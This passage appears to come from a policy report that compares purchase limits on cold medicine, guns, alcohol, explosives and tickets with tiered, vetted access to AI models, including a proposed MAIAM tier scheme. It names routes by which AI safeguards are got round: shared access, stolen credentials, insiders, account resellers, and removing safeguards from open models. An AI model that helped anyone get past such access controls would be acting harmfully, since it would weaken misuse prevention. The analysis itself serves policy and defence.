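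*MAIAM* would let regulators decide who may use each class of model. It places every system in one of three tiers:

*T* = max{*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S}

A system would get a separate tier for its capability, its autonomy, its area of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four would apply, so a fairly weak model that can act alone for long periods may still belong in the top tier. A regulator would have less reason than a developer to approve doubtful customers, because it earns nothing from their business.

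Under *MAIAM*, investigators could trace every use of a top-tier system to an accountable party. The Chinese work on straw principals shows that this may not be enough, because the accountable party could be a recruit. *MAIAM* doesn't consider a vetted user who acts for someone else, but it does accept that weights will leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that restrictions concentrate capability in fewer hands.

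All three proposals rest on argument rather than trials of a complete system. Wybitul notes that nobody has tested the suggested classifiers on these risk categories. *MAIAM* cites experiments showing that people can remove safeguards from open models, but it has no experimental evidence that its tiers would reduce misuse. Anthropic's test of its cyber tiers did not cover customer vetting. To test the vetting, a developer could hire people with genuine credentials to apply on behalf of an undisclosed client, then record how many of them its reviewers and monitoring detect.

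### The eight cases side by side

The table's last column gives the best available measure for each case. Only the first three rows include estimates of how a limit changed buying, use or harm outside a test.

| Case | Unit limited | Who checks | Main route of diversion | What the seller or authorities see after the sale | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold medicine | Grams per person per day and per 30 days | Pharmacy staff, often with a shared database | Paid recruits who each stay under the cap | Purchase records, but not use | About 36% fewer laboratories found after state restrictions; no clear change in drug use |
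| Handguns | Guns per buyer per month, or a permit | Dealers, with police checks for some permits | Straw purchasers and unlicensed dealers | Little until police recover and trace a gun | Virginia's share of traced guns in the north-east fell from 35% to 16%; studies link permits to fewer gun homicides |
| Alcohol, tobacco and cannabis | Buyer's age; ounces of cannabis | Shop assistants | Friends, relatives and strangers; shops that ignore the limit | Almost nothing | Drinking days rise by 21% and deaths by 9% when Americans reach the legal drinking age |
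| Explosives precursors | Strength of the product, or a licence | Officials for private buyers; sellers for most businesses | Buyers with a plausible business | Sales records and reports of theft or loss, but not use | No reliable estimate, because attacks are rare |
| Concert tickets | Tickets per customer per event | Ticket websites | Brokers with many accounts | Resales on the seller's own platform; entry, if tickets carry names | No estimate of the limits' effect; five brokers allegedly obtained 246,407 tickets |
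| Vetted cyber access | Types of request; approved users per organisation | The developer | Approved users who share access; stolen credentials | Requests and answers, unless the customer is exempt from data retention | Safeguards interrupted all 50 trials without approval, 46 of 50 in the lowest tier and none in the middle tier; no estimate of harm prevented |
| Vetted biology access | Types of request; approved institutions | The developer and the customer's institution | Insiders who pass on answers; tools that anyone can download | Requests to hosted models; nothing from downloaded ones | The approved model refused 9.4% of hazardous questions, against 29.2% for the general one; no estimate of harm prevented |
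| Resale of AI accounts | Use per account; customer's country | The developer, partly through automated checks | Resellers with pools of accounts | Often the requests, but not the person behind them | Bans closed thousands of accounts, but some operators soon returned; no estimate of the change in total use |
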